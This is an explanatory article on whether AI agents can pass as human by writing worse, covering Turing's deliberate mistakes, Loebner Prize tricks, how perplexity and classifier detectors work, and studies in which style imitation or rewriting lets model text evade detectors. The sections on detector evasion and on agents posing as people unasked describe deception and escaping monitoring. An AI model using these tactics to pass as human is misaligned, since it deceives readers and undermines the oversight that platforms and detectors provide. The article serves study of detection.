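# Can AI agents pass as human by deliberately writing worse?

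## What it means to pass as human by writing worse

A language model passes as human when whoever judges its text thinks a person wrote it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, write correct, even, tidy and well-informed prose by default. This polish can give them away, because many people now suspect a machine when they see a neat paragraph that ends with an offer of help. A model may therefore be more likely to pass as human if it deliberately writes worse.

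If someone on a cooking forum asks whether cooked rice freezes well, a chatbot would by default answer something like, "Yes, cooked rice freezes very well. Cool it quickly, ideally within an hour, then store it in airtight portions for up to a month. Reheat it until it is steaming hot throughout. Would you like some tips on keeping the grains separate?" A person typing on a phone might write, "yeah i do it all the time, just dont leave it sitting out first. no idea how long it keeps tho".

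The two answers agree about the rice, but the hurried one is shorter, has no capitals, is missing an apostrophe, and offers no further help. Its writer admits not knowing how long rice keeps, which the chatbot's answer included, and mentions personal details, a freezer and a habit. A model could make any of these changes without the others.

A chatbot's polished writing comes from its training. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to continue a passage with the words likely to come next. The result, called a base model, has no fixed style. Given the start of a badly spelled forum post, it tends to continue with bad spelling, as such posts usually do. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the usual form of a chatbot. Raters tend to like answers that are correct,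 complete and easy to read, so the training pushes the model towards those qualities. The original training text included plenty of careless writing, but researchers have to measure how well the tuned model can still write that way on request.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. It might browse a site, post a comment or fill in a form, then read the result and choose its next action. To pass as human, an agent has to seem human in everything it does, including actions that involve no writing, whereas a chatbot only has to seem human for a few replies.

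### Three kinds of "worse"

Surface errors are misspellings, missing capitals, odd punctuation and grammar mistakes that leave the content unchanged. "Cool it withing an hour, Bacillus cereus spores survive cooking adn make a toxin at room temp" has two misspellings and a comma splice, but its writer still clearly knows more about rice than most people do.

A model feigns ignorance when it denies knowledge or abilities it has. It can do this without making any language errors. For example, a capable model that writes "I'm afraid I have no idea. I have never tried freezing it" falsely claims ignorance in correct English.

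People often mistake plain or personal style for bad writing. "Yes. I freeze it flat in bags on Sunday and it lasts me till Thursday" contains no mistakes or feigned ignorance, and many readers would prefer it to the chatbot's version. A model that writes this is being dishonest, because it has no freezer, but the prose is good. Style imitation means writing in the manner of a particular person or group, whether or not that manner is worse. A model may pass as human this way without writing any worse.

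Misspelling words, feigning ignorance and adopting a personal style call for different abilities. Misspelling a word is easy, but misspelling the words that people misspell, about as often as they do, may not be. A model needs an accurate idea of what an ordinary person knows to feign ignorance well. A personal style has to stay consistent throughout the conversation. A test that adds typing errors to chatbot prose therefore doesn't show how well a model would feign ignorance or maintain a personal style.

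### Turing's arithmetic

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the idea of deliberate mistakes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so the interrogator could set some arithmetic and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

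Turing's sample dialogue includes an example. The machine declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* points out that the correct answer is 105721, and adds that a mathematician of Turing's ability is unlikely to have left the error there by accident. It is also an error a person could easily make, since forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds gives 105621.

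Turing wrote that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. To pass as human, then, a machine has to make the kinds of mistakes a person would make, though it doesn't have to be wrong all the time. Turing's imaginary machine gets a sum wrong, then moments later correctly finds a checkmate in fifteen seconds.

Turing still held this view two years later, when he said in a 1952 BBC radio discussion that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the remark in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

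The refused sonnet and the bad sum are both feigned ignorance, in the wide sense that includes feigned inability. Turing's machine spells perfectly.

### The Loebner Prize and the typing errors

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest that put Turing's test into practice. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, ten judges drawn from the public conversed by keyboard with six programs and two people. Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist won, and five of the judges took it for a person. According to *On Artificial Intelligence*, which comments on a 1992 Economist editorial about the result, the program succeeded partly because it mimicked human typing errors.

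The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at the contest, explained the result differently in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The rules confined each conversation to a single topic, and Weintraub had entered his program under "whimsical conversation", which is more a way of talking than a topic. A program that echoes the judge's words and drifts into non sequiturs looks broken in a conversation about Burgundy wine, but that behavior fits a whimsical one. Robert Epstein, who ran the contest, made a similar point to Discover (1992), saying that people are tolerant of poets, wise men and the mentally ill, and accept them as human "even if what they say is nonsense".

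The transcripts that Shieber prints contain slips such as "therfore", so PC Therapist may well have had typing errors built in. We can't tell how much they helped, since no version without them took part. The program's success was also smaller than it sounds. Judges had about seven minutes with each contestant, the rules forbade them to use "trickery or guile", and on average they still ranked both humans above the program.

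The same contest offers better evidence that people can be mistaken for computers because they are well informed. Cynthia Clay, one of the two human contestants, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges took her for a computer. Shieber reports that at least one of them reasoned that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". None of the programs in the contest had such knowledge, so the judges were relying on what they imagined a computer to be like.

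The 1996 contest is the clearer case for typing errors. *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, from the University of St Andrews, confirms that Jason Hutchens programmed the winner. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, written before the contest, Hutchens (1997) complained that judges could see messages as contestants typed them, so he had to simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors "to have a chance of winning". He treated this as a condition of entry and put most of his design effort elsewhere. After reading transcripts of earlier contests, he decided that the biggest giveaway was programs repeating themselves word for word, so he wrote a large stock of replies and made sure his program never used one twice.

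Hutchens also found that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. This is nearly the reverse of the rice example because the machines have changed. Programs of the 1990s were terse, repetitive and ignorant, so people stood out by having something to say. Today's chatbots are fluent and know a great deal, so saying less now seems more human. Writing "worse" here means departing from whatever judges at the time expect of a machine.

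Another entrant, Thomas Whalen, tried a character with reasons not to know things. His program for the 1995 contest posed as a barely literate cleaner who read no books or newspapers and missed prime-time television because of night shifts. It lost to Weintraub's. According to Hutchens, Whalen concluded that judges had little patience with "I don't know" and were more comfortable with a non sequitur. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that made headlines in 2014, had more success with the same device, posing as a thirteen-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. Critics objected that judges had attributed its bad grammar and patchy knowledge to youth, IEEE Spectrum reports.

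IEEE Spectrum presents Goostman as an enactment of Turing's idea, but Turing's machine could do the sum and hid that ability. Goostman and Whalen's cleaner really could not answer, and their characters supplied an excuse. A capable model today is in the position of Turing's machine, so the record of the 1990s offers little evidence of how well it would hide what it can do.

### Told to pass, or choosing to

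In the Loebner programs, a programmer decided every trick in advance. A language model can come to disguise itself in other ways. An operator may give it a persona prompt, which describes a character to play, including a background and a way of talking. An operator may also just tell the model to pass as human and leave the method to it. Or the model may present itself as a person without being told to, because that helps with some other task. Saying that the model "chooses" the disguise in this last case need only mean that it produced the disguise without anyone asking for one.

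Most of the evidence concerns models acting on instructions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt and in 36% when it did not. In both conditions, the researchers had told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The comparison therefore shows how much the persona prompt helps, but not what the model would do if no one told it to pass as human.

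When a model passes as human under instruction, that shows it can do so, but not whether it would do so unasked. If models disguise themselves only on request, the number of disguised agents online depends on how many people want them, and each has an operator who knows about it. If models sometimes do it unasked, an agent that someone set up for a harmless task may be posing as a person without its operator's knowledge.

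Some cases fall between style imitation and deception. A shop owner might ask for chatty, lower-case replies to suit the brand, without intending to deceive anyone, but customers may still think a person wrote them.

### Four audiences

Whether an AI agent can pass as human by writing worse depends on who or what is judging it, because a live chat partner, a reader, a monitor and a detector have different evidence.

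A live partner can ask questions and base each one on the last answer. At a press conference after the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, or ask the same question several times. The contest's rules prohibited both methods, but people can use them in ordinary life. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse in 1995, when the organisers lifted the restrictions and used judges from the computer industry. So even anyone claiming that a machine "passed in live chat" should say who it chatted with and what they were allowed to try.

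A reader has only the finished text. In an early experiment that Shieber describes, psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, Kenneth Colby's program for simulating one. They did no better than chance at telling the patients from the program. The psychiatrists could not ask questions of their own, and they expected a paranoid patient to give evasive, disconnected answers. Readers do have the advantage of being able to take their time and compare several texts. Twenty comments from the same account may all be sloppy in the same way, even if each looks natural on its own.

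A monitor is a person, platform or program that tries to find out which accounts or actions online belong to AI agents. Monitors see behaviour as well as text, such as how fast an account replies, when it is active, and what it clicks on and in what order. Judges in the 1996 contest could watch the typing, which a transcript would not preserve, so Hutchens had to fake a typing rhythm as well as the words. Turing's machine also waited half a minute before getting its sum wrong. An account whose posts read like a tired teenager's could convince every reader and still be obvious to its host platform if it posted every four minutes for three days. An agent that keeps plausible hours and clicks at a human pace may still be revealed by the text of its first long message.

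A detector is software that judges from a text alone whether a machine wrote it, often by measuring how predictable the words are. The invented freezer might win over a reader, but such software treats it as a few more words to measure. A text can therefore seem natural to readers and still have the statistical patterns of machine prose, or escape the software and still not sound human. Developers also have to decide which machine text their detectors should learn to find. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the usual target is only a subset of what models can write, probably the kind that common and direct prompts produce. Deliberately worse writing departs from that kind, but whether it departs far enough to escape detection depends on what the software measures.

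## How detectors work and why polish gives models away

A detector gives each text a score and labels it "AI" if the score is above a cut-off set by whoever runs the software. Lowering the cut-off catches more AI text but raises the false-positive rate, the share of human texts labeled as AI. Raising the cut-off lowers that rate but increases the false-negative rate, the share of AI texts the detector misses. A detector with no false positives may still miss most AI text, which is why the research group Epoch AI reports both rates in its tests of commercial detectors.

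Some developers embed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, in their models' text. Without one, a detector must rely on the text's ordinary properties. It can measure how predictable the words are, or it can use a classifier, a program trained on a large collection of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. A misspelling affects these two methods very differently.

### Scoring by perplexity

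Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "Cool the rice and put it in the", the word "fridge" might get 0.6 and "cathedral" almost nothing. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) A perplexity detector runs a finished text through a model and notes, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the word that is really there. It then combines the probabilities p of all N words into one number:

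perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

The logarithm of a word's probability is zero if the word was certain to come next, and more negative the less likely the word was. The formula averages these logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm with exp. The result, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step, so low perplexity means predictable text.

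If ten words each have a probability of 0.5, the logarithm of each probability is about −0.693, and so is the average. Perplexity is then exp(0.693), or 2, which means the text is about as predictable as a series of coin tosses. If the writer misspells one of the words and its probability drops to 0.0001, the logarithm for that word falls to about −9.21. The ten logarithms then add up to −15.45, the average is −1.545, and perplexity rises to about 4.7.

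One slip has more than doubled the score, but only because the text is so short. In a hundred words, the same slip would raise perplexity from 2 to about 2.2. A writer would need ten such slips to get back to 4.7. (The example also leaves the other words' probabilities alone. In practice, a misspelling can change what the model expects next.)

Machine text tends to score low because a model chooses words it rates as probable, and another model with similar training will rate most of them as probable too. Polish lowers the score further because standard spelling, regular grammar and common phrases in their usual places are easy to predict.

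Early detectors also measured how much perplexity varied across a text, a property called burstiness. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), the first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to calculate the perplexity of each sentence, then took the standard deviation of the results. If the sentences in one passage have perplexities of 9, 10 and 11, and those in another have 4, 6 and 20, both passages average 10, but the standard deviation is about 0.8 for the first and 7.1 for the second. People tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, so GPTZero treated low variation as a sign of AI. A model that put one similar error in every sentence would raise its text's perplexity, but the text would still look suspiciously regular by this measure.

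Some subjects call for unusual words whoever is writing, and later methods try to correct for this. Binoculars uses two language models and compares how improbable the text is with how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. Fast-DetectGPT tests whether small changes in wording would consistently make the text less probable, as they should if a model had already picked the probable words. Both methods still depend on the probabilities that language models assign.

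The detector in *Who Wrote This?* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) relies on the observation that human texts usually contain more grammatical errors than machine texts. It runs a text through a grammar-correction program and measures how much the program changes. If there is little to correct, the text was probably written by AI. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a review of the field, also reports that machine text is more grammatically standardised and that classifiers can exploit this. Of all the designs here, a detector that counts corrections should be the easiest to mislead with deliberate mistakes, because it treats errors as evidence of a human writer.

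Detectors that rely on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, are known to misclassify famous texts. Bradley Emi of the detector company Pangram notes in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (2025) that such detectors label the Declaration of Independence as AI. Pangram explains elsewhere that the Declaration appears thousands of times in models' training data, so every word is easy to predict. Pangram sells a competing type of detector, but its explanation follows directly from the perplexity formula, which doesn't take authorship into account.

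### Training a classifier on examples

To build a classifier, developers collect human texts, generate others with language models, and label each text by its origin. A neural network takes in a text and outputs a probability for each label. When the output is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to make the right label more probable. After many rounds, the network can label texts it was not trained on. Nobody gives it a list of suspicious words, and its developers may not know exactly which features it uses.

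GPTZero now works this way, so descriptions of it as a perplexity tool are out of date. In *GPTZero* (2026), Adam, Cui and colleagues describe a training database of more than 28 million documents, mostly news and web articles. They chose a trained classifier because it did better than perplexity-based methods on the kind of text it had trained on. The classifier sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, with a separate category for human writing that an AI has polished.

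What a classifier learns depends heavily on its training texts. If it were trained on human restaurant reviews and AI essays, it would learn to tell reviews from essays. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram's developers address this with a method they call synthetic mirroring. For each human text, a model writes a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length, so that mainly the manner of writing differs. The developers then run the classifier on a large stock of human writing, add the texts it wrongly labels as AI to the training data, and train it again.

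The misspelling that raised perplexity from 2 to 4.7 may not change a classifier's score at all. An improbable word always raises perplexity, but a misspelling affects a classifier only as far as misspellings helped to separate human from AI texts in training. If the AI examples also contained misspellings, the classifier is unlikely to have learned to treat one as a sign of a human writer. The classifier also uses the rest of the text. Typing "withing" in the middle of a tidy explanation of bacterial spores changes one word and leaves the order of the points, the phrasing and the sentence rhythm as they were.

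Classifiers can nonetheless learn to use surface errors as a shortcut for identifying human text. Adam and colleagues describe a collection of scientific papers in which the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had proper capitals and spacing. A network trained on it could learn that lower case means human, and any model could then pass by dropping its capitals. GPTZero's developers try to find and remove such differences before training. They also add AI texts that other software has reworded, so that the network learns to label those as AI too. Outsiders can't check how thorough this is, because the company keeps the architecture and many of the settings secret.

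Classifiers seem to be far better than the older scoring methods at detecting text from current models. Adam and colleagues tested detectors on five kinds of text, with 1,000 human examples and 1,000 AI examples of each. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast wrote the AI texts. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars, a scoring method, caught 41.9% of the AI essays and 1.2% of the AI product reviews. GPTZero, a classifier, caught 99.7% and 98.3%. The scoring methods rely on older open models to estimate how probable each word is, and those estimates no longer match what the newest chatbots write.

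GPTZero's own staff ran that comparison, and outsiders have ranked the products differently. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas placed GPTZero in a second tier of commercial detectors, behind Pangram. When software had altered AI texts to escape detection, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught most. A few months later, GPTZero's developers reported the reverse, with GPTZero catching 93.5% of altered texts and Pangram 49.7%. By then they had trained GPTZero on samples from services that alter texts this way. The two teams tested different texts and different versions of the detectors, so their results need not conflict, but they suggest that a detector's success depends on how closely the test resembles its training data.

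### Base models and the traces of tuning

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), by Xu, Zhong and colleagues, illustrates Geng and Poibeau's complaint that detectors target only a subset of machine text. A base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart each continued from the first sentences of 256 human-written passages, including news stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts. GPTZero and Pangram then scored the continuations without the human opening.

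GPTZero and Pangram scored text written entirely by two versions of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model that anyone can download from Meta. The base version's text got an average human probability of 96.7% from GPTZero and 98.8% from Pangram, while the tuned version's text got 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of the same size, and when an AI wrote the opening sentences.

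Xu and colleagues infer that the detectors respond to traces of instruction tuning, and of the surrounding text, more than to any constant mark of machine origin. This inference combines two separate claims, that tuning causes the difference in scores and that the detectors would miss machine text without those traces, perhaps because there is little else to find.

The evidence for the claim about tuning is good. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a separate comparison of tuned and base models on fiction, opinion pieces, college essays, news and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, and discarded base-model text that had become nonsense. Pangram labelled 98.5% of the tuned models' texts as AI and only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero's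 figures were 84.5% and 2.9%.

The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. The base models received plain text to continue, while the tuned models received a written instruction, and this difference could have caused some of the gap. They therefore gave three pairs of base and tuned models the same plain text. The tuned versions were still labeled AI more often, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B, so the form of the request explained only part of the gap. Xu and colleagues also found that when they trained tuned models further on ordinary web text, without using a detector, the models' continuations regained much of the human score.

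It is harder to say which effect of tuning the detectors respond to. Tuning makes prose more fluent. When Anand and colleagues used a language model to compare tuned texts with base texts, it rated the tuned texts more fluent about 94% of the time and more relevant about 97% of the time. A person who scored a small sample also tended to favor the tuned texts. The texts that looked human to the detectors were therefore also the worse ones. A tuned model that writes clumsily on purpose should be harder to catch if the detectors respond to fluency itself, but clumsiness may change little if they respond to deeper habits, such as how a model arranges its points or which phrases it tends to use. Neither team asked a tuned model to write badly, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

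Base-model text has detectable regularities of its own. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), Basani and Chen trained a detector called DivEye, which measures how predictability varies across a text. Their training set included writing by a base model and several tuned versions. DivEye then classified base-model text correctly 97.33% of the time, and reached 100% on some of the tuned versions. The test was small, with 600 texts in all, and was made easier by using the same models the detector had trained on.

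The most likely explanation for the commercial detectors' failure is therefore that their developers had little reason to train them on base-model text, since their customers worry about chatbots, which are tuned. Adam and colleagues concede that GPTZero can generalise poorly to "lower quality" models such as GPT-2 and OPT, both of which are base models, and attribute this to gaps in the data. This is consistent with what Xu and colleagues found three months later, although here too the models are both lower quality and untuned, so either trait could explain the result.

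"Detectors track tuning" fairly describes how two leading products handled small, downloadable models in 2026. It isn't a limit on what detectors can do, and a detector company could narrow the gap by changing its training data. The result also has limited use for someone who wants an agent to pass as human, because agents have to follow instructions and so generally run on tuned models, which the detectors catch. There are methods for rewriting a tuned model's text so that detectors classify it as human, including one from Xu and colleagues.

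Detectors also did worse on short texts in several studies cited by Geng and Poibeau. Anand and colleagues chose source texts long enough for continuations of at least 250 words, the recommended minimum for commercial detectors. The hurried reply about freezing rice has about twenty words. A model posing as a person in a comment thread may therefore avoid detection better by writing short comments than by misspelling words.

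### When weaker writing looks more like AI

Misspellings raise perplexity, but a small vocabulary, which is also common in weak writing, lowers it. A writer who knows fewer words often uses the most common one available, which is also the one to which a model gives the highest probability. If the ten words in the earlier example each rise from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, perplexity falls from 2 to about 1.7. A few errors may not offset this. If one word in a hundred is a misspelling with a probability of 0.0001 and the rest are at 0.6, perplexity is about 1.8. A perplexity detector would therefore rate this writer as more machine-like than someone who makes no errors and chooses slightly less obvious words.

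Careful professional writing can have the same effect. The European Patent Convention requires patent claims to be clear and concise. Banerjee (2026) argues in *The Perplexity Trap* that this rule pushes human drafters towards the predictable, uniform prose that language models produce. Low perplexity can come from a limited vocabulary, strict professional rules or the fame of a text, as well as from machine authorship.

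In the early years of detectors, this hurt people writing in a second language most. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives an average false-positive rate of 61.22%. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays, and all seven flagged the same 18, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

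Liang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors mislabeled far fewer of the TOEFL essays as AI-written after ChatGPT made the word choices richer, and more of the American essays after it simplified the wording.

The detectors classified nearly all of the American eighth-graders' essays as human, even though students of about thirteen don't usually write polished prose. Weak writing in general therefore can't explain this result. Narrow word choice is a better explanation, and the vocabulary experiments support it. However, the two groups differed in age, task and subject, and the samples were small. The detectors also date from early 2023, so the 61% figure doesn't necessarily apply to current products.

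A much larger study from August 2026 avoids comparing different groups of writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from a professional editing service, each in its original form and as a native speaker had edited it. Most were academic papers or application essays. Between the two versions the author and the content stay the same, while the English becomes more correct. About 105,000 of the pairs date from before ChatGPT, so an AI label on any of these is almost certainly a false positive. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on them. Seven of the results show the range:

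| Detector | What it uses | Originals labelled AI | Edited versions labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | How high each word stands among a model's predictions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier trained on text from GPT-2 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Classifier trained to withstand rewording | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Effect of small changes in wording on probability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
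| LastDE+ | Changes in predictability within the text | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Classifier trained on text from many models | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models' probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rates of 0% and 100% are weaker evidence than they seem. Park and colleagues converted each detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off at 0.5 for all of them, without adjusting it to the material. A rate of 100% may mean only that the cut-off was in the wrong place for that detector. The 0% rate for Binoculars doesn't prove that it is good, since the study contained no AI texts for it to miss, and GPTZero's developers found that Binoculars missed nearly all AI product reviews. Park and colleagues also report some baseline rates inconsistently, giving 88.3% for RADAR in one place and 75.8% in another.

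The study had no native writers for comparison either, so it can't show that the errors mainly affect people writing in a second language. RoBERTa's errors probably don't, since Jabarian and Imas found that an open RoBERTa detector labelled roughly 30 to 78% of human text as AI across the conditions they tested.

Comparing the two versions of each document gives firmer results, because the same cut-off applied to both. The editing made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to label a human text as AI, and MAGE less likely. For several detectors, the shift in score grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least-edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most-edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation between documents.

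The rise for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ is compatible with the 2023 study, in which improving the English of non-native writers reduced false positives, because the improvements were of different kinds. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT replaced plain words with richer ones, which makes a text harder to predict. The professional editors corrected grammar and phrasing, which makes a text easier to predict, and barely changed the range of vocabulary. Errors and rare words raise perplexity, while correct grammar and common words lower it.

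MAGE's scores are harder to explain. Park and colleagues suggest that trained classifiers such as MAGE rely on higher-level patterns in AI text, but they did not test which ones. Removing errors from a human text made MAGE more likely to classify it as human, so there is no reason to expect that adding errors to a machine's text would help it pass this classifier.

None of the 13 detectors was a commercial product, and companies that sell detectors report much lower error rates. According to GPTZero, its version 5.0 wrongly flagged none of 10,402 student essays, 914 of them by people learning English. A sample of 914 is small enough that the true error rate for English learners could still be up to about 0.3%. Pangram (2026) says its version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native writing, but doesn't claim to have eliminated them. Both companies did their own testing. However, Geng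 and Poibeau cite a 2025 analysis by Li and Wan in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to how well the writer knew English.

GPTZero says it trained a model to predict whether a text was probably written by someone using a second language, and that it uses the prediction to reduce bias. If that makes the detector less likely to flag such a text, a machine that imitates a learner could benefit too, much as Eugene Goostman did when judges excused its English. Error rates on genuine learners' essays can't show whether this happens, because the test would also need machine imitations.

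## Tests of detectors when models imitate human writers

The leading detectors rarely miss text that instruction-tuned models write in their default style. In 2026, Epoch AI tested what happens when models give up that style. It had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models at the time, imitate individual writers.

Epoch first collected five passages of about 500 words from each of 99 authors, 495 in total. A third of the authors were bloggers, a third fiction writers and a third scientists. All the passages date from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them. Epoch gave each model an author's five passages and had it write a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its choice. Epoch then reduced that subject to a request of a few words, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave the request to the same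 model without the author's passages. This produced 297 imitations and 297 ordinary AI texts on matching subjects.

Epoch ran all the texts through Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, another commercial classifier, and took each product's own verdict at its default setting:

| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages labelled AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI texts missed, basic request | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
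| AI texts missed, style imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

With the basic request, GPTZero missed two texts, Originality.ai missed one and Pangram missed none. When the models imitated human writers, GPTZero missed 32, Originality.ai 53 and Pangram 30. Only Originality.ai labeled any human writing as AI, and 16 of its 19 false positives were fiction.

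Other studies also found that detectors catch most of the text models write in response to ordinary requests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of texts by recent models. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, asked four models from 2024 and 2025 for clear, human-like prose. Pangram missed at most 2% of the results in any genre, Originality.ai about 4% and GPTZero 7%. These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the test texts. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. Even so, asking a model to sound human seems to do little to help it evade Pangram, while showing it a person's writing helps somewhat more.

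Epoch chose well-known authors, so its models were imitating accomplished prose. A model can imitate a novelist while still spelling correctly, using good grammar and drawing on everything it knows, so the test covers style imitation but doesn't show how detectors would handle careless or ignorant writing. It does offer some evidence on whether detectors respond to fluency or to deeper habits. The imitations that escaped detection were presumably still fluent, which suggests that fluency alone isn't enough for a detector to label a text as AI. But even Originality.ai caught 82% of the imitations, so the models usually kept some recognisable habits while writing in someone else's style.

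### What to do with "Mixed"

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "Mixed", meaning that a person wrote part of it and an AI the rest. Epoch counted these labels as misses, since a model had written every word of the imitations. They made up 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and 6 of GPTZero's 32. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

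Counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections adds no false positives in Epoch's sample, because neither detector gave a "Mixed" verdict to any of the 495 human passages, but this may not hold elsewhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for both detectors on application essays when only "AI" verdicts count. When "Mixed" verdicts also count, GPTZero's rate rises a little and Pangram's rises much more. Anyone who treats "Mixed" as proof of AI would catch more imitations but also accuse more people who wrote their own essays.

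### Why scientific writing escapes more often

Scientific writing accounts for 25 of Pangram's 30 misses and 24 of GPTZero's 32. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, five of GPT-5.5's and four of Claude's. Originality.ai had more trouble with GPT-5.5, missing 13 of 33. These figures don't establish which model imitates scientists best, because there are so few texts for each model and the ranking changes with the detector.

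The stricter conventions of scientific writing may explain the difference between genres. Scientists describe their methods in an impersonal tone, with set phrases and in a fixed order. A model that follows these conventions makes fewer choices and has fewer chances to show its habits. In a short story, it has to choose the names, images, dialogue and ending. Epoch did not test this explanation.

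For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed a paragraph or a proof from mathematics-heavy papers from 2019 to 2021 and had a model write the missing passage in the style of the paper. Pangram 3.3.2, the version Epoch used, flagged 58% of the paragraphs by five frontier models and 13% of the proofs, compared with 75% of Epoch's scientific imitations. The models here had the rest of the paper to imitate, and many of the passages contained formulas, which leave even less room for personal style. The newer Pangram 4 flagged 80% of the paragraphs and 36% of the proofs.

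Much of the problem lay in Pangram's cut-off. When Huang and colleagues lowered it until Pangram 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages, the software caught 91% of the paragraphs and 88% of the proofs. They set this cut-off using only 3,000 human passages, so it depends on about three false positives. They also trained their own detector on images of scientific pages. It caught 93% of the paragraphs and 92% of the proofs at the same false-positive rate, with a cut-off based on roughly 350,000 human passages. Imitated scientific writing can therefore be detected at high rates, but general-purpose detectors in 2026 were poorly adjusted to it.

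### Rewriting answers in an author's style

*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) found a much larger effect with the detector from QuillBot, a company that sells writing software. The researchers started with 991 AI answers to everyday questions about subjects such as cooking, budgeting and looking for work. Gemini then rewrote each answer in the style of one of 55 authors, using a sample of that author's prose. QuillBot's median score fell from 100% AI to 0%, and the mean fell from 67.9% to 11.2%.

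QuillBot's detector missed more than a quarter of the AI texts even before Gemini rewrote them, giving 269 of the original answers a score below 20%. Among the 699 answers it had recognised, with scores of 50% or more, rewriting lowered the mean score from 95.1% to 12.0%.

It is less clear that imitation caused the fall. Ameen and colleagues did not test answers that Gemini rewrote without a sample of the author's writing, and rewriting of any kind might have had much the same effect. Gemini usually turned the answer into an essay, and the median length grew from 92 words to 428. The researchers did not measure whether the essays kept the original meaning. They also changed the instructions to Gemini during the study, and their records don't show which version of Gemini they used.

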